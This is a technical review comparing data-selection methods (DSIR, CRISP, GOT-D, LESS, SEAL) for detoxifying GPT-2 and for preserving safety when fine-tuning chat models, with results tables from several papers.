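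Random drawing is meant to preserve the variety of the target. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with coin flips. The pool is 90% heads, and the aim is to pick ten flips that look like they came from a fair coin. Tails get a weight of 5 and heads a weight of 0.56, so taking the ten highest weights yields ten tails, a sample more lopsided than the pool. With weighted random drawing, the average share of heads was 44% from a pool of 100 flips and 50% from a pool of 500. If a sample of acceptable text includes some heated but civil argument, random drawing should keep some of it, while taking the highest-weighted documents may leave only the most distinctively polite prose.

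Long documents weaken this advantage. The random term has a standard deviation of about 1.3 regardless of length, while differences between log weights grow with length. In the three-bucket example, a document of 100 entries with the target's proportions has a log weight of 4.0, and one with the pool's proportions has −4.7, so the first is about 6,300 times as likely to be drawn. When gaps are that large, random drawing picks almost the same documents as taking the highest weights. Xie and colleagues prove that the selected features follow the target distribution, but only if the weights are correct and the pool is unlimited.

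### The contrast with GPT-3's quality filter

OpenAI filtered web text for GPT-3 with a classifier that gave each document a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for how much it resembled curated text (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). OpenAI kept a document if a random number from a Pareto distribution exceeded $1-s$. With OpenAI's setting, the chance of keeping a document was $(2-s)^{-9}$.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) point out in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that an ideal classifier's score increases with the importance weight $w$. If the classifier learns from equal amounts of target and pool text, its score is $s = w/(1+w)$. This rule and DSIR therefore estimate the same ratio and differ mainly in how they use it to select documents.

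| Importance weight | Ideal classifier score | Chance of being kept by GPT-3's rule | Relative chance on one DSIR draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.6% | 1 |
| 1.728 | 0.63 | 6.0% | 5.8 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 91.5% | 333 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 99.9% | 33,333 |

GPT-3's rule treats the last two documents almost alike, while DSIR makes one a hundred times as likely to be selected as the other on any single draw. GPT-3's rule also keeps about 0.2% of documents with a score of zero. Its random term adds some variety, but the amount is not tied to the target. The Pareto setting strongly affects how much text the rule keeps. *The Pile* (2021) reports that a setting of 3 kept 24% of its web text, whereas OpenAI's setting of 9 would have kept 6%.

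Many later filters drop the random term and keep a fixed fraction of documents with the highest scores. Nait Saada and colleagues compared this approach with importance sampling by training 350-million-parameter models. When the target was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, importance sampling produced models that predicted OpenOrca better, but models trained on the top-scoring documents did better on ARC-Easy, a school science test. When the target was ARC-Easy itself, importance sampling also did better on the test. They argue that keeping the top-scoring documents removes text typical of the pool, including most of its junk, rather than reproducing the target faithfully. They did not test toxicity, but a developer who wants less abuse may care more about removing the worst text than about matching a polite sample in every respect.

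### Results on language tasks

Xie and colleagues ran two main experiments. In the first, they selected 25 million chunks of text for each of eight classification tasks, continued training RoBERTa on them, and then fine-tuned it on the task. The target sample was the task's own training text without its labels. In the second, they trained new small models, the size of BERT, on text selected to resemble Wikipedia and books, and tested them on GLUE, a set of English understanding tasks. Both experiments measured accuracy on classification and similar tasks, not toxicity. *Get more for less* (2024) later reported toxicity results, using two toxicity scorers on text from GPT-2.

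| Training text | Average F1, eight domain tasks | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.20 | – |
| Random selection | 82.58 | 80.25 |
| GPT-3-style classifier | 82.88 | 79.85 |
| Same classifier, highest scores only | 83.65 | 81.47 |
| DAPT on expert-chosen text | 83.46 | – |
| DSIR | 83.76 | 82.30 |
| DSIR, highest weights only | – | 81.38 |

DSIR has the best average in both columns. On the domain tasks, it beats random selection by 1.2 points, but four fifths of that lead comes from two of the eight tasks, classifying why a computer science paper cites another (72.86 against 67.51) and identifying relations between chemicals and proteins (85.51 against 83.14). On sorting news stories and film reviews, the difference is 0.1 points or less. DAPT on expert-chosen text also produced its largest gains in fields unfamiliar to the model.

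Removing the random term from the selection rule of GPT-3's classifier raised its average on the domain tasks from 82.88 to 83.65, only 0.11 below DSIR. Most of DSIR's advantage over the classifier on these tasks therefore comes from avoiding that random term rather than from importance weighting. On GLUE, the gap between DSIR and selecting the classifier's highest-scoring documents is larger, at 0.8 points.

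The GLUE results call for some caution because the experiment varied more than the selection method. DSIR and the classifier chose from text that had first been filtered to remove very short, repetitive or number-heavy chunks, while random selection drew from the unfiltered pool. The filter alone doesn't explain the result, since the classifier also chose from filtered text and still scored below random selection. Xie and colleagues suspect that the classifier gained nothing because *The Pile*'s web text had already been filtered with a similar classifier. They also lowered the learning rate for DSIR's model after training failed at the rate used for the other models.

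### Measuring how close the selection comes to the target

To check a selection without training a model on it, Xie and colleagues define a measure called KL reduction. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. KL reduction is the divergence between the target and the pool minus the divergence between the target and the selected text, averaged over the targets of interest:

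$$\text{KL reduction} = \text{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{pool}) - \text{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{selected})$$

In the three-bucket example, the KL divergence between the target and the pool is 0.040. If the selected documents had bucket frequencies of 0.58, 0.30 and 0.12, the divergence between the target and the selected documents would be 0.002, a KL reduction of 0.038.

Across eight selection methods, KL reduction had a correlation of 0.82 with average F1 on the domain tasks. That makes it a useful early check, though a correlation from eight points is rough, and the measure uses the same word counts that DSIR is built to match. It would be a poor check on toxicity, because common words dominate the measure and most toxic words are rare. If a slur accounts for one in 10,000 entries in the pool and one in 100,000 in the target, the difference adds less than 0.0001 to the divergence.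 A selection could therefore keep every occurrence of the slur and still achieve almost the highest possible KL reduction.

### When the target is wrong

DSIR depends on a sample that represents the text the developer wants. Xie and colleagues tested this by selecting text for each of their eight tasks and trying each selection on all eight. The worst selection for a task lowered F1 by 6% on average, and by 30% for spotting extremely partisan news.

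The average score was 82.9 when the text had been selected for the other task in the same field, but 81.2 when the target came from a different field. The 81.2 average is lower than the scores with randomly selected text and with no further training.

Text selected to resemble computer science papers worked well for tasks in other fields, perhaps because it came from the widest mix of sources, while text selected to resemble product and film reviews transferred poorly. For detoxification, a target sample of non-toxic text should therefore also match the subjects and styles that the finished model will need. If the sample contained only encyclopedia articles, DSIR would favour encyclopedic vocabulary and select against friendly conversation along with abuse. Xie and colleagues warn that the method can amplify biases in the target sample. They also suggest using DSIR to reduce bias in models,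 but they did not try this.

### A rerun with larger models

More recent results for DSIR are weaker. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters from scratch on 70 billion tokens each. They selected text from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, two web collections already filtered for quality, using seven common-sense and science tests as the target. They measured accuracy on those seven tests and four others.

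| Model size and pool | Target tests, random | Target tests, DSIR | Other tests, random | Other tests, DSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 billion, DCLM | 58.85 | 59.85 | 46.57 | 43.79 |
| 3.33 billion, DCLM | 62.95 | 63.01 | 48.75 | 46.23 |
| 1.34 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 59.12 | 60.15 | 42.60 | 41.14 |
| 3.33 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 62.80 | 62.77 | 44.85 | 43.39 |

The smaller models gained about one point on the target tests, the larger ones gained almost nothing, and all four lost 1.5 to 2.8 points on the other tests.

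Document length explains much of the disappointing result on the target tests. Kim and colleagues weighted whole documents rather than chunks of equal length, and DSIR's preference for short ones was so strong that it needed about 300 million documents from DCLM to reach 70 billion tokens. They then tried a version that uses the average log ratio per entry,

$$\bar w(z) = \frac{\log w(z)}{\sum_j z_j}$$

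and keeps the documents with the highest averages. With DCLM and the larger model, this raised the target score to 65.54, against 62.95 for random selection. The change mixes two alterations, since the new version also drops the random draw, and each result comes from a single training run. Scores on the other tests remained below those of random selection in all four settings. Correcting for length made DSIR better at hitting its target but did not remove the cost elsewhere.

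Kim and colleagues' own filter did better than either version in most comparisons. It evaluates each document by how removing it would change the collection's word frequencies, and discards the documents that pull those frequencies furthest from the target. On the larger DCLM model, the filter scored 66.26 on the target tests and 49.56 on the others. These experiments measured accuracy and vocabulary similarity, so they don't show whether the better filter would also produce a less toxic model. DSIR is still used as a baseline. *Aligning the Query Space* (2026), for example, compares its selection method with DSIR, using 10,000 chunks of Wikipedia as the target.

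### Clustered importance sampling

One way to go beyond word counts is to compare groups of similar texts. Grangier, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling*, call their version CRISP. They cut a web collection of more than 30 trillion tokens into passages of 1,024 tokens, computed a sentence embedding for each passage, and grouped similar passages into clusters, usually about 260,000 of them. A cluster $c$ then has the importance weight

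$$w(c) = \frac{P(c \mid \text{target})}{P(c \mid \text{pool})}$$

If a cluster holds 8% of the target sample and 2% of the pool, its weight is 4. During training, the program picks a cluster according to its frequency in the target, then picks a passage from that cluster at random. The second step assumes that the target's text and the pool's text are interchangeable within a cluster.

The assumption seems to work well for subject matter. With a model of 1.3 billion parameters and science questions as the target, accuracy on ARC-Easy rose from 58.4% to 71.3%. When the target was MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, CRISP raised accuracy on it from 30.1% to 33.4%. Using CRISP for only the last tenth of training still gave 32.9%, so it is suitable for choosing text for continued pretraining and, in principle, for DAPT.

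CRISP is as sensitive to its target as DSIR. When Grangier and colleagues selected text for a test of mathematical and programming solutions, accuracy on ARC-Easy was 42.4%, compared with 58.4% after ordinary training. Mixing the three targets equally gave the best average across the tests, which suggests that a developer can limit such losses by using a broader target.

CRISP can also run short of text. When Grangier and colleagues restricted the pool to 120 billion tokens, the model trained on each selected passage about 22 times on average, and the benefit had disappeared by late in training. With very fine clustering (16.7 million clusters), the model predicted the target sample better than new questions from the same test, which is a sign of overfitting.

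CRISP's assumption about clusters is its weak point for reducing toxicity. A cluster of posts about immigration may contain both civil arguments and abuse. If CRISP picks that cluster, it draws both in the proportions found in the pool, even if every post in the target sample is civil. It can reduce toxicity only where the embeddings put hostile and civil passages in different clusters. More clusters might separate them better, but would leave fewer target examples for estimating each cluster's frequency. In their main experiments, Grangier and colleagues measured perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy, not toxicity, so how well CRISP separates tone from topic is still an open question.

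## A direct comparison on GPT-2 under two toxicity scorers

Xie and colleagues tested DSIR on classification tasks, and Gehman and colleagues tested lowest-toxicity selection before DSIR existed. *Get more for less*, by Feiyang Kang, Hoang Anh Just and colleagues, is apparently the only published work to compare the two methods on toxicity. Kang and colleagues continued training the smallest GPT-2 on 10,000 or 20,000 samples of OpenWebText, using different rules to choose the samples. By Perspective's scores, lowest-toxicity selection worked fairly well, but DSIR did slightly worse than random selection.

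Kang and colleagues focused mainly on their own method, GOT-D (Gradients of Optimal Transport for Data Selection). They designed it to select unlabelled text for a short round of training that prepares a model for a task with few labelled examples. Detoxification was one of several tests.

### Five ways of choosing the same number of samples

Random selection and lowest-toxicity selection worked as in earlier experiments. DSIR and one version of GOT-D each used a small sample of clean text as the target. The other version of GOT-D used toxic examples instead and selected text to move the model away from them.

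The lowest-toxicity method that Kang and colleagues label RTP, after RealToxicityPrompts, is the recipe that Gehman and colleagues called DAPT, with 20,000 samples instead of about 152,000 documents. The results with 20,000 samples therefore compare DSIR with DAPT for detoxification, although no baseline has that name. In their classification experiments, Kang and colleagues use "DAPT" for text from a source that matches the task, such as biomedical papers for a biomedical task. They probably left that baseline out here because OpenWebText is a single source.

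| Training text | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Same, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Same, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| DSIR | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Random selection | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Lowest-toxicity selection | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| GOT-D, toxic examples | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
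| GOT-D, clean target | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

All these scores come from Perspective. Unchanged GPT-2 looks much less toxic here than in 2020, when its toxicity probability on toxic prompts was 0.88. Changes to Perspective since then may explain part of the gap, so only comparisons within the table are reliable.

The random baseline supplies a comparison missing from the 2020 experiment. On toxic prompts, random text lowered toxicity probability by 9 points and lowest-toxicity text by 23, so about two fifths of the improvement came without any selection. The proportion is similar on non-toxic prompts (5 points of 12). The closest equivalent in 2020, a run on random documents with toxicity tags, had suggested a smaller share, about a sixth. One likely reason random text helped is that OpenWebText contains about half as many toxic documents as GPT-2's original training data.

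DSIR gave no measurable benefit over random selection and may have been slightly worse. Kang and colleagues report standard deviations over five random seeds for their classification tests but none for toxicity, so some of the 5-point gap may be luck. But DSIR also did worse with 10,000 samples, scoring 0.64 on toxic prompts against 0.60 for random selection. On non-toxic prompts, it did worse by 2 points with 10,000 samples and 3 with 20,000.

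Doubling the number of samples helped some selection rules more than others. On toxic prompts, it lowered the toxicity probability by a further 8 points for GOT-D with a clean target and 5 for lowest-toxicity selection, but by only 2 for random selection and 1 for DSIR. The probability for GOT-D with toxic examples stayed at 0.39.

Two published claims about GOT-D need correcting. The text of the full paper gives GOT-D's toxicity probability on toxic prompts as 0.21, but the table gives 0.28. The 0.21 is probably the fall in expected maximum toxicity, reported by mistake. The introduction to the workshop version says that 10,000 samples reduced GPT-2's toxicity by 30%. This appears to mean 31 percentage points, from 0.67 to 0.36, which is a relative reduction of 46%.

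### The same models under OpenAI's scorer

Kang and colleagues used Perspective both to choose the training text for lowest-toxicity selection and to score the resulting model. They therefore scored the models' output again with OpenAI's Moderation API, which flags categories of harmful content such as hate and harassment. The next table gives toxicity probabilities on toxic prompts for models trained on 20,000 samples, with each model's difference from the random baseline.

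| Training text | Perspective | Moderation | Against random, Perspective | Against random, Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 0.67 | 0.62 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| DSIR | 0.63 | 0.58 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Random selection | 0.58 | 0.55 | – | – |
| Lowest-toxicity selection | 0.44 | 0.52 | −0.14 | −0.03 |
| GOT-D, clean target | 0.28 | 0.29 | −0.30 | −0.26 |

Lowest-toxicity selection's advantage over random selection falls from 14 points under Perspective to 3 under Moderation. The shape of the metric doesn't explain this drop. If all prompts carried the same risk over 25 continuations, lowest-toxicity selection would cut the risk per continuation by 33% relative to random selection under Perspective, but by only 8% under Moderation.

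One possible explanation is that the selection favored text that Perspective wrongly scored as low in toxicity, such as politely worded contempt. A second scorer with different weaknesses would be less likely to make the same errors on the model's output.

The two services may also be measuring different things. Perspective's definition of toxicity centres on rudeness, so selecting by its scores may remove a lot of swearing that Moderation does not score as harmful. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.598, which is consistent with both explanations. Under either one, a developer who cares about what Moderation flags would have gained very little here by scoring the candidates with Perspective instead of drawing them at random.

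GOT-D's lead over random selection shrank only from 30 points to 26 under Moderation, so that scorer can still detect improvement. GOT-D uses labels to identify its clean examples, but it doesn't rank the candidates by a toxicity score, so it is less likely to benefit from one scorer's mistakes. DSIR doesn't rank by toxicity score either, which made its result consistent across the two scorers, but its reduction from the unchanged model was only 4 points under both.

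### How GOT-D ranks candidate text

GOT-D relies on optimal transport, a mathematical way of measuring how far apart two collections are. Each text becomes a point in space through its embedding. The distance between the collections is the least total work needed to move the points of one onto the other:

$$\text{OT}(\mu,\nu)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the cost of moving from text $i$ in the first collection to text $j$ in the second, and $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of the first collection that makes that move. Together, the moves must make the first collection's distribution match the second's exactly.

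DSIR looks for text that resembles the target. Kang and colleagues argue that this is the wrong aim when the budget is small, because the model keeps nearly everything it learned before. In their account, a lightly fine-tuned model behaves as if it had trained on a blend of old and new text, with a small weight $\lambda$ on the new:

$$\text{blend} = (1-\lambda)\times\text{pretraining text} + \lambda\times\text{selected text}$$

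The blend should be close to the target, and the selected text need not be.

In their example, a model's pretraining text is 99% about cats and 1% about dogs, and its task is half about each. Matching the task would mean selecting half the data from text about cats, which the model already knows well. Selecting only text about dogs does more to fill the gap in its knowledge. As a numerical example, let the cost of moving a text from cats to dogs be 1 and let $\lambda$ be 0.02.

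| Selected text | Dogs in the selection | Dogs in the blend | Distance from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | 1.00% | 0.490 |
| Matched to the task | 50% | 1.98% | 0.480 |
| Dogs only | 100% | 2.98% | 0.470 |

The all-dog selection closes about twice as much of the distance as the matched one.

Real text doesn't come with such neat categories, so GOT-D works out a gradient for each candidate. The gradient is the rate at which the distance to the target would change if that candidate became slightly more common. It comes almost free, because optimal transport is a linear programme, and solving one also yields a kind of price for each item. If $f_i$ is the price of candidate $i$, $\bar f$ the average price in the candidate pool and $U$ the set of $k$ selected texts, the approximation amounts to

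$$\text{change in distance}\approx\lambda\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in U} f_i-\bar f\right)$$

In the example, cats have a dual potential of 1 and dogs have 0, so the pool's average is 0.99. Selecting only dogs changes the distance by $0.02\times(0-0.99)=-0.0198$, which agrees with the table. GOT-D solves the transport problem once, sorts the candidates by dual potential and takes the $k$ lowest. Kang and colleagues report that this step takes a few minutes for millions of samples on GPUs.

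The calculation uses the candidate pool to approximate the pretraining text. This is reasonable for GPT-2 because OpenWebText is an imitation of its training data. It would be less reasonable for a model whose developers disclose little about its training data.

GOT-D's approximation also depends on $\lambda$ being small. With enough new text, selecting only text about dogs would produce a model trained on too little text about cats. In the example, matching becomes better once the new text carries about two thirds of the weight. The values GOT-D uses to rank texts also don't change as the selection grows, so nothing in the ranking stops it from taking thousands of very similar texts.

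### What the cleaner models lost

The following figures are for the models trained on 20,000 samples. The perplexity test uses OpenWebText, and accuracy is an average over several language tasks.

| Training text | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 34.2 | 42.2 |
| DSIR | 30.4 | 42.1 |
| Random selection | 29.4 | 42.9 |
| Lowest-toxicity selection | 31.0 | 41.3 |
| GOT-D, toxic examples | 30.4 | 42.6 |
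| GOT-D, clean target | 33.8 | 40.8 |

Every trained model has a lower perplexity than the unchanged GPT-2, but this is weak evidence that detoxification improved the model's predictions. The test text comes from the same corpus as the training text, so almost any further training on that corpus should lower perplexity. When Gehman and colleagues tested their model on text from GPT-2's original corpus, perplexity rose slightly.

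Random selection is the fairer baseline. It lowered perplexity by 4.8, while GOT-D with a clean target lowered it by 0.4, so the text GOT-D chose must have been quite unlike a typical page of OpenWebText. The GOT-D model's accuracy on the task questions was also 2.1 points lower than the random-selection model's and 1.4 points lower than unchanged GPT-2's. Neither scorer's toxicity scores show whether such a model has learned to discuss contentious subjects politely or has drifted towards uncontroversial ones.

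The version of GOT-D that used toxic examples better balances reducing toxicity with preserving performance. Measured by Perspective, it was less toxic than lowest-toxicity selection on both kinds of prompt, and it had lower perplexity and higher accuracy. The same held with 10,000 samples. Compared with random selection, it lowered toxicity probability on toxic prompts by 19 points, while perplexity rose by 1.0 and accuracy fell by 0.3 points. This may be the most attractive result in the comparison for a developer who has to keep a model useful, though it gets less attention than the version with the lowest toxicity.

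### Why DSIR trailed random selection

DSIR did lower GPT-2's toxicity a little. The puzzle is that random text, chosen with no target at all, lowered it more.

Kang and colleagues argue, as in the cat-and-dog example, that methods that match a target waste much of a small budget on text the model already knows. This explains why DSIR did worse than GOT-D, but not why it did worse than random selection. By the same reasoning, a well-matched selection should always beat a random one, as it does in the example (0.480 against 0.490), because it at least moves the blend towards the target. Something else must have gone wrong, perhaps in the matching. The explanations that follow are inferences from the published figures and other work on DSIR, and no one has tested them on toxicity.

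**Clean text is nearly the same as ordinary text.** About 97.9% of OpenWebText documents score below 0.5. Suppose that the target were a perfect sample of those documents, and that DSIR could compute the weights without error. Every non-toxic document would then have the weight

$$w=\frac{1}{0.979}\approx 1.02$$

and every toxic document a weight of zero. Out of 20,000 random documents about 420 would be toxic, and DSIR would replace those 420 with ordinary ones. The other 98% of the selection would be no different from a random draw. A stricter definition of clean text would sharpen the contrast, but even a flawless DSIR would start with much less to work with than when its target is chemistry abstracts.

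With real word counts, such a faint signal is easy to drown. DSIR estimates the target's frequencies from a sample, and chance decides which words that sample happens to contain. If the sample has $T$ entries (words and word pairs) spread over $K$ buckets, the resulting error in the log weight of a document with $n$ entries has a standard deviation of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{nK}{T}}$$

With a clean sample of half a million words (about a million entries), DSIR's usual 10,000 buckets and a 500-word document, the error in the log weight is about 3.2. That is enough to make one non-toxic document 24 times as likely to be drawn as another, when in this example the two should be equally likely. The error is larger with real text because words cluster by topic. A few long articles about football in the clean sample would be enough to make DSIR favour documents about football.

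This problem also occurs outside toxicity research. *LESS* (2024), which proposes a method for selecting instruction-tuning data, used DSIR as a baseline and attributed DSIR's weak results mainly to the difficulty of learning reliable word frequencies from a small target sample. Changing the number of buckets doesn't solve this, because more buckets leave too few examples in each, while fewer buckets group more unrelated words together.

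**DSIR may have supplied less text.** In the same experiments, DSIR tended to prefer short sequences, and Kim and colleagues traced a bias of this kind to the way it sums over all of a document's entries. If the samples in the GPT-2 experiment varied in length, 20,000 DSIR samples may have held fewer words than 20,000 random ones, and a shorter training run changes a model less. Consistent with this, DSIR's model changed less than the random one in both perplexity (3.8 against 4.8) and toxicity. Counting the tokens in each selection would show whether DSIR supplied less text.

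**A selection that faithfully reproduces its target is about as toxic as the target.** Lowest-toxicity selection doesn't have this limit, because it takes the cleanest text in the pool. The documents that Gehman and colleagues chose this way had an average toxicity score of 0.021. DSIR could reach that level only if its target sample were already that clean, or if it dropped the random draw and kept the documents with the highest weights. Xie and colleagues found that dropping the draw hurt performance on general language tasks, where variety is useful, but for detoxification a developer may want only the cleanest documents. The limit explains only why DSIR did worse than lowest-toxicity selection. It doesn't explain how DSIR compared with random selection, which doesn't seek out the cleanest text either.

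A different denominator might also help. DSIR compares the target with the pool, and here the two are almost alike. Comparing clean text with toxic text would emphasize the words that separate them. Suppose a slur makes up one entry in 100,000 in clean text, one in 10,000 in the pool and one in 200 in toxic text. Each use of the slur then cuts a document's weight to a tenth if the denominator is the pool, and to a five-hundredth if it is toxic text. GOT-D's good results with toxic examples make the idea more plausible, but that version differs from DSIR in several other ways.

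**Word counts may be the wrong features.** GOT-D compares texts by embeddings from a model fine-tuned on the target task, which can capture a hostile tone even when no single word reveals it. Kang and colleagues tested the effect of the features on AG News, a news-topic classification task. With simple token-based features, GOT-D scored 53.0, almost the same as DSIR's 53.1. With an off-the-shelf sentence embedder, it did nearly as well as with the one tuned to the task.

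That result fits poorly with the cat-and-dog explanation. On AG News, GOT-D's advantage over DSIR came from its features, and the gradient rule on its own seems to have added nothing. Toxicity may be different, because hostility often lacks the distinctive vocabulary of a news topic. But Xie and colleagues found that DSIR did worse with embeddings than with word counts on general language tasks, so embeddings may not help it reduce toxicity either. The obvious experiment is to run DSIR with GOT-D's embeddings and GOT-D with DSIR's word counts, and measure toxicity in both cases.

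Of these explanations, the weak signal combined with noisy word frequencies seems the most likely to have made DSIR perform no better than random selection. A shortage of text could then have made it perform worse. Neither explanation implies that importance resampling is flawed in principle, and the method would do better with a larger target sample and features that capture tone.

### A budget far below DSIR's design

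Xie and colleagues used DSIR to select 25 million chunks of text for continued pretraining and 51.2 million for training from scratch. A selection of 20,000 samples is less than a thousandth of either. GOT-D was designed for small selections, and its developers ran the comparison. They had more reason to set up their own method carefully than to look for the settings that suited DSIR best.

The small budget can't fully explain the result, however, because DSIR had some success with small selections in Kang and colleagues' classification experiments on BERT. Using 150,000 samples, they tested several selection rules on the eight domain tasks that Gururangan and colleagues had used.

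| Training text | Average F1, eight domain tasks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 82.70 |
| Text from all domains | 82.81 |
| DSIR | 82.98 |
| DAPT on text from the matching domain | 83.11 |
| GOT-D | 83.83 |

DSIR beat text from all domains, the baseline closest to random selection, by only 0.17. On the GLUE tests, 50,000 DSIR samples raised BERT's average from 82.39 to 83.25, close to GOT-D's 83.43. Three quarters of that gain came from the paraphrase-recognition test. These results suggest that DSIR can help with a modest number of samples when the target has a distinctive vocabulary, which clean web text lacks.

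All the toxicity results also depend on one sample of clean text and one model, which has 124 million parameters and dates from 2019. A different sample would have produced different word frequencies and perhaps a different ranking of DSIR and random selection. A larger model may already separate civil from hostile writing more sharply, so a few thousand polite documents could change its behaviour more. It may also have had so much pretraining that they change nothing.

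*TAROT*, a later selection method from 2025, also minimises the transport distance between selected and target data, but its experiments cover image segmentation, motion prediction and instruction tuning. Repeating the toxicity comparison on a model as small as GPT-2 would take little compute. It would need several clean samples, the same number of tokens for every method, and a version of DSIR that corrects for length. Kim and colleagues have already tested such a version for other purposes.

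## Selecting fine-tuning examples for chat models

GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives, so detoxifying it means making some words less likely. A chat model has already been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, and the main worry is that it will comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning often makes this problem worse, even when the data is ordinary. In *DataShield*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Microsoft's Phi-3-medium on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. The resulting model complied with 62% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a test covering 11 categories of harm.

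A selection method that lowers toxicity may not make a chat model less likely to comply with harmful requests, because a harmful answer can be polite. Fine-tuning data for a chat model also has to preserve its existing tendency to refuse such requests, whereas the training text for GPT-2 had to reduce a tendency to produce toxic text that the model had learned in pretraining.

Harmless examples can also make a chat model less safe. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a fine-tuned model's predictions with those of the original safe model and a deliberately unsafe one. The fine-tuned model shifted most towards the unsafe one in the first few tokens of an answer, where it began to comply instead of refusing. Leaving the first five tokens of every answer out of training made the model safer but less useful. Almost all answers in ordinary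 instruction data start by helping, which may be enough to weaken the model's tendency to refuse.

### Word counts, gradients and learned weights

All three main selection methods start from a set of examples that the developer trusts. DSIR uses this safe set as the target and the fine-tuning set as the pool it selects from. Each example is an instruction with its answer. A harmful request followed by a refusal shares much of its vocabulary with the same request followed by help, so DSIR's word counts are a weak guide to whether the answer refuses or helps.

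LESS compares what the examples would do to the model. An example's gradient shows how its loss (the model's prediction error on it) changes with each parameter, and training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. If a candidate $z$ and a trusted example $z'$ call for similar changes, training on $z$ should also improve the model's predictions on $z'$. For one training step with learning rate $\eta$, the change in the loss on $z'$ is approximately

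$$\ell(z';\theta_{t+1})-\ell(z';\theta_t)\approx-\eta\,\langle\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t),\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t)\rangle$$

LESS first trains the model briefly on a random 5% of the pool and saves a copy after each of four passes. For every candidate, it computes the update $\Gamma$ that Adam, the usual training algorithm, would make, and compresses it to 8,192 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between updates. The score adds up the similarities over the saved copies $\theta_i$, each weighted by its average learning rate $\bar\eta_i$:

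$$\text{influence}(z,z')=\sum_i\bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\nabla\ell(z';\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

LESS uses cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the updates. Short answers tend to have larger gradients, so LESS would otherwise favour them heavily. DSIR has the same problem for a different reason.

LESS selects fine-tuning examples to improve particular skills. Given a Bengali question-answering example, two simpler methods picked Bengali text from unrelated tasks, while LESS picked an English question-answering example. *LESS* reports that DSIR did worse than random selection on all three skills tested. On multilingual question answering, with only nine target examples, DSIR scored 44.5, random selection 52.7 and LESS 56.2. The drawback of LESS is the computation it needs: calculating the gradients for about 270,000 candidates took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

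SEAL learns a weight for each example instead of calculating one from a fixed formula. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, state the aim as a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\omega}\ L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_\omega),\qquad\text{where }\theta_\omega\text{ minimises }\ L_{\text{tune}}(\theta)=\frac{\sigma_1(\omega)\,\ell(\theta;z_1)+\dots+\sigma_N(\omega)\,\ell(\theta;z_N)}{N}$$

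The inner problem is to fine-tune the model on $N$ examples, with weight $\sigma_i(\omega)$ on example $i$, which gives the parameters $\theta_\omega$. The outer problem is to choose the weights that minimize $L_{\text{safe}}$, the fine-tuned model's average loss on the safe examples.

Retraining the model for every possible set of weights would take far too long, so SEAL trains two copies side by side. One copy, $\theta$, learns from the safe data and the weighted fine-tuning data, and the other, $\hat\theta$, learns only from the weighted fine-tuning data. After looking at example $j$, SEAL updates its selector with step size $\alpha$:

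$$\omega\leftarrow\omega-\alpha\,\big(\ell(\theta;z_j)-\ell(\hat\theta;z_j)\big)\,\nabla\sigma_j(\omega)$$

Suppose an example has a loss of 2.0 for the copy trained on safe data and 1.4 for the other copy. The gap of 0.6 suggests that the example conflicts with the safe data, so its weight falls.

Shen and colleagues' experiments used a variant that needs less compute because it drops the second copy and treats its loss as zero. The full method would barely lower the weight of a harmless example with losses of 2.0 and 1.9, but the variant penalises it for the whole 2.0, just because it is hard to predict. The examples that SEAL ranked lowest for Llama-3 fit this pattern. One gives friendly encouragement to someone who wants to train a dog to attack people, while another only states where the European University Association has its headquarters.

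### Win rates on a mixed fine-tuning set

Shen and colleagues built a fine-tuning set of 90,000 ordinary examples from SlimOrca, an instruction collection, and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into bad answers. Each selection method kept 80% of the set. GPT-4 compared the answers of models fine-tuned on these selections with those of a model fine-tuned on the full set, so a 50% win rate means no improvement. The table shows win rates on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) and on HEx-PHI.

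| Training data | Llama-3-8B, HH | Llama-3-8B, HEx-PHI | Merlinite-7B, HH | Merlinite-7B, HEx-PHI | Pythia-2.8B, HH | Pythia-2.8B, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 50.8 | 56.3 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 54.2 | 55.5 |
| DSIR | 57.6 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 56.4 | 50.6 | 50.4 |
| SEAL | 60.2 | 69.3 | 76.7 | 61.5 | 62.2 | 54.5 |
| Everything, plus 2–3% safety examples | 58.0 | 64.5 | 64.4 | 62.9 | 47.0 | 52.8 |

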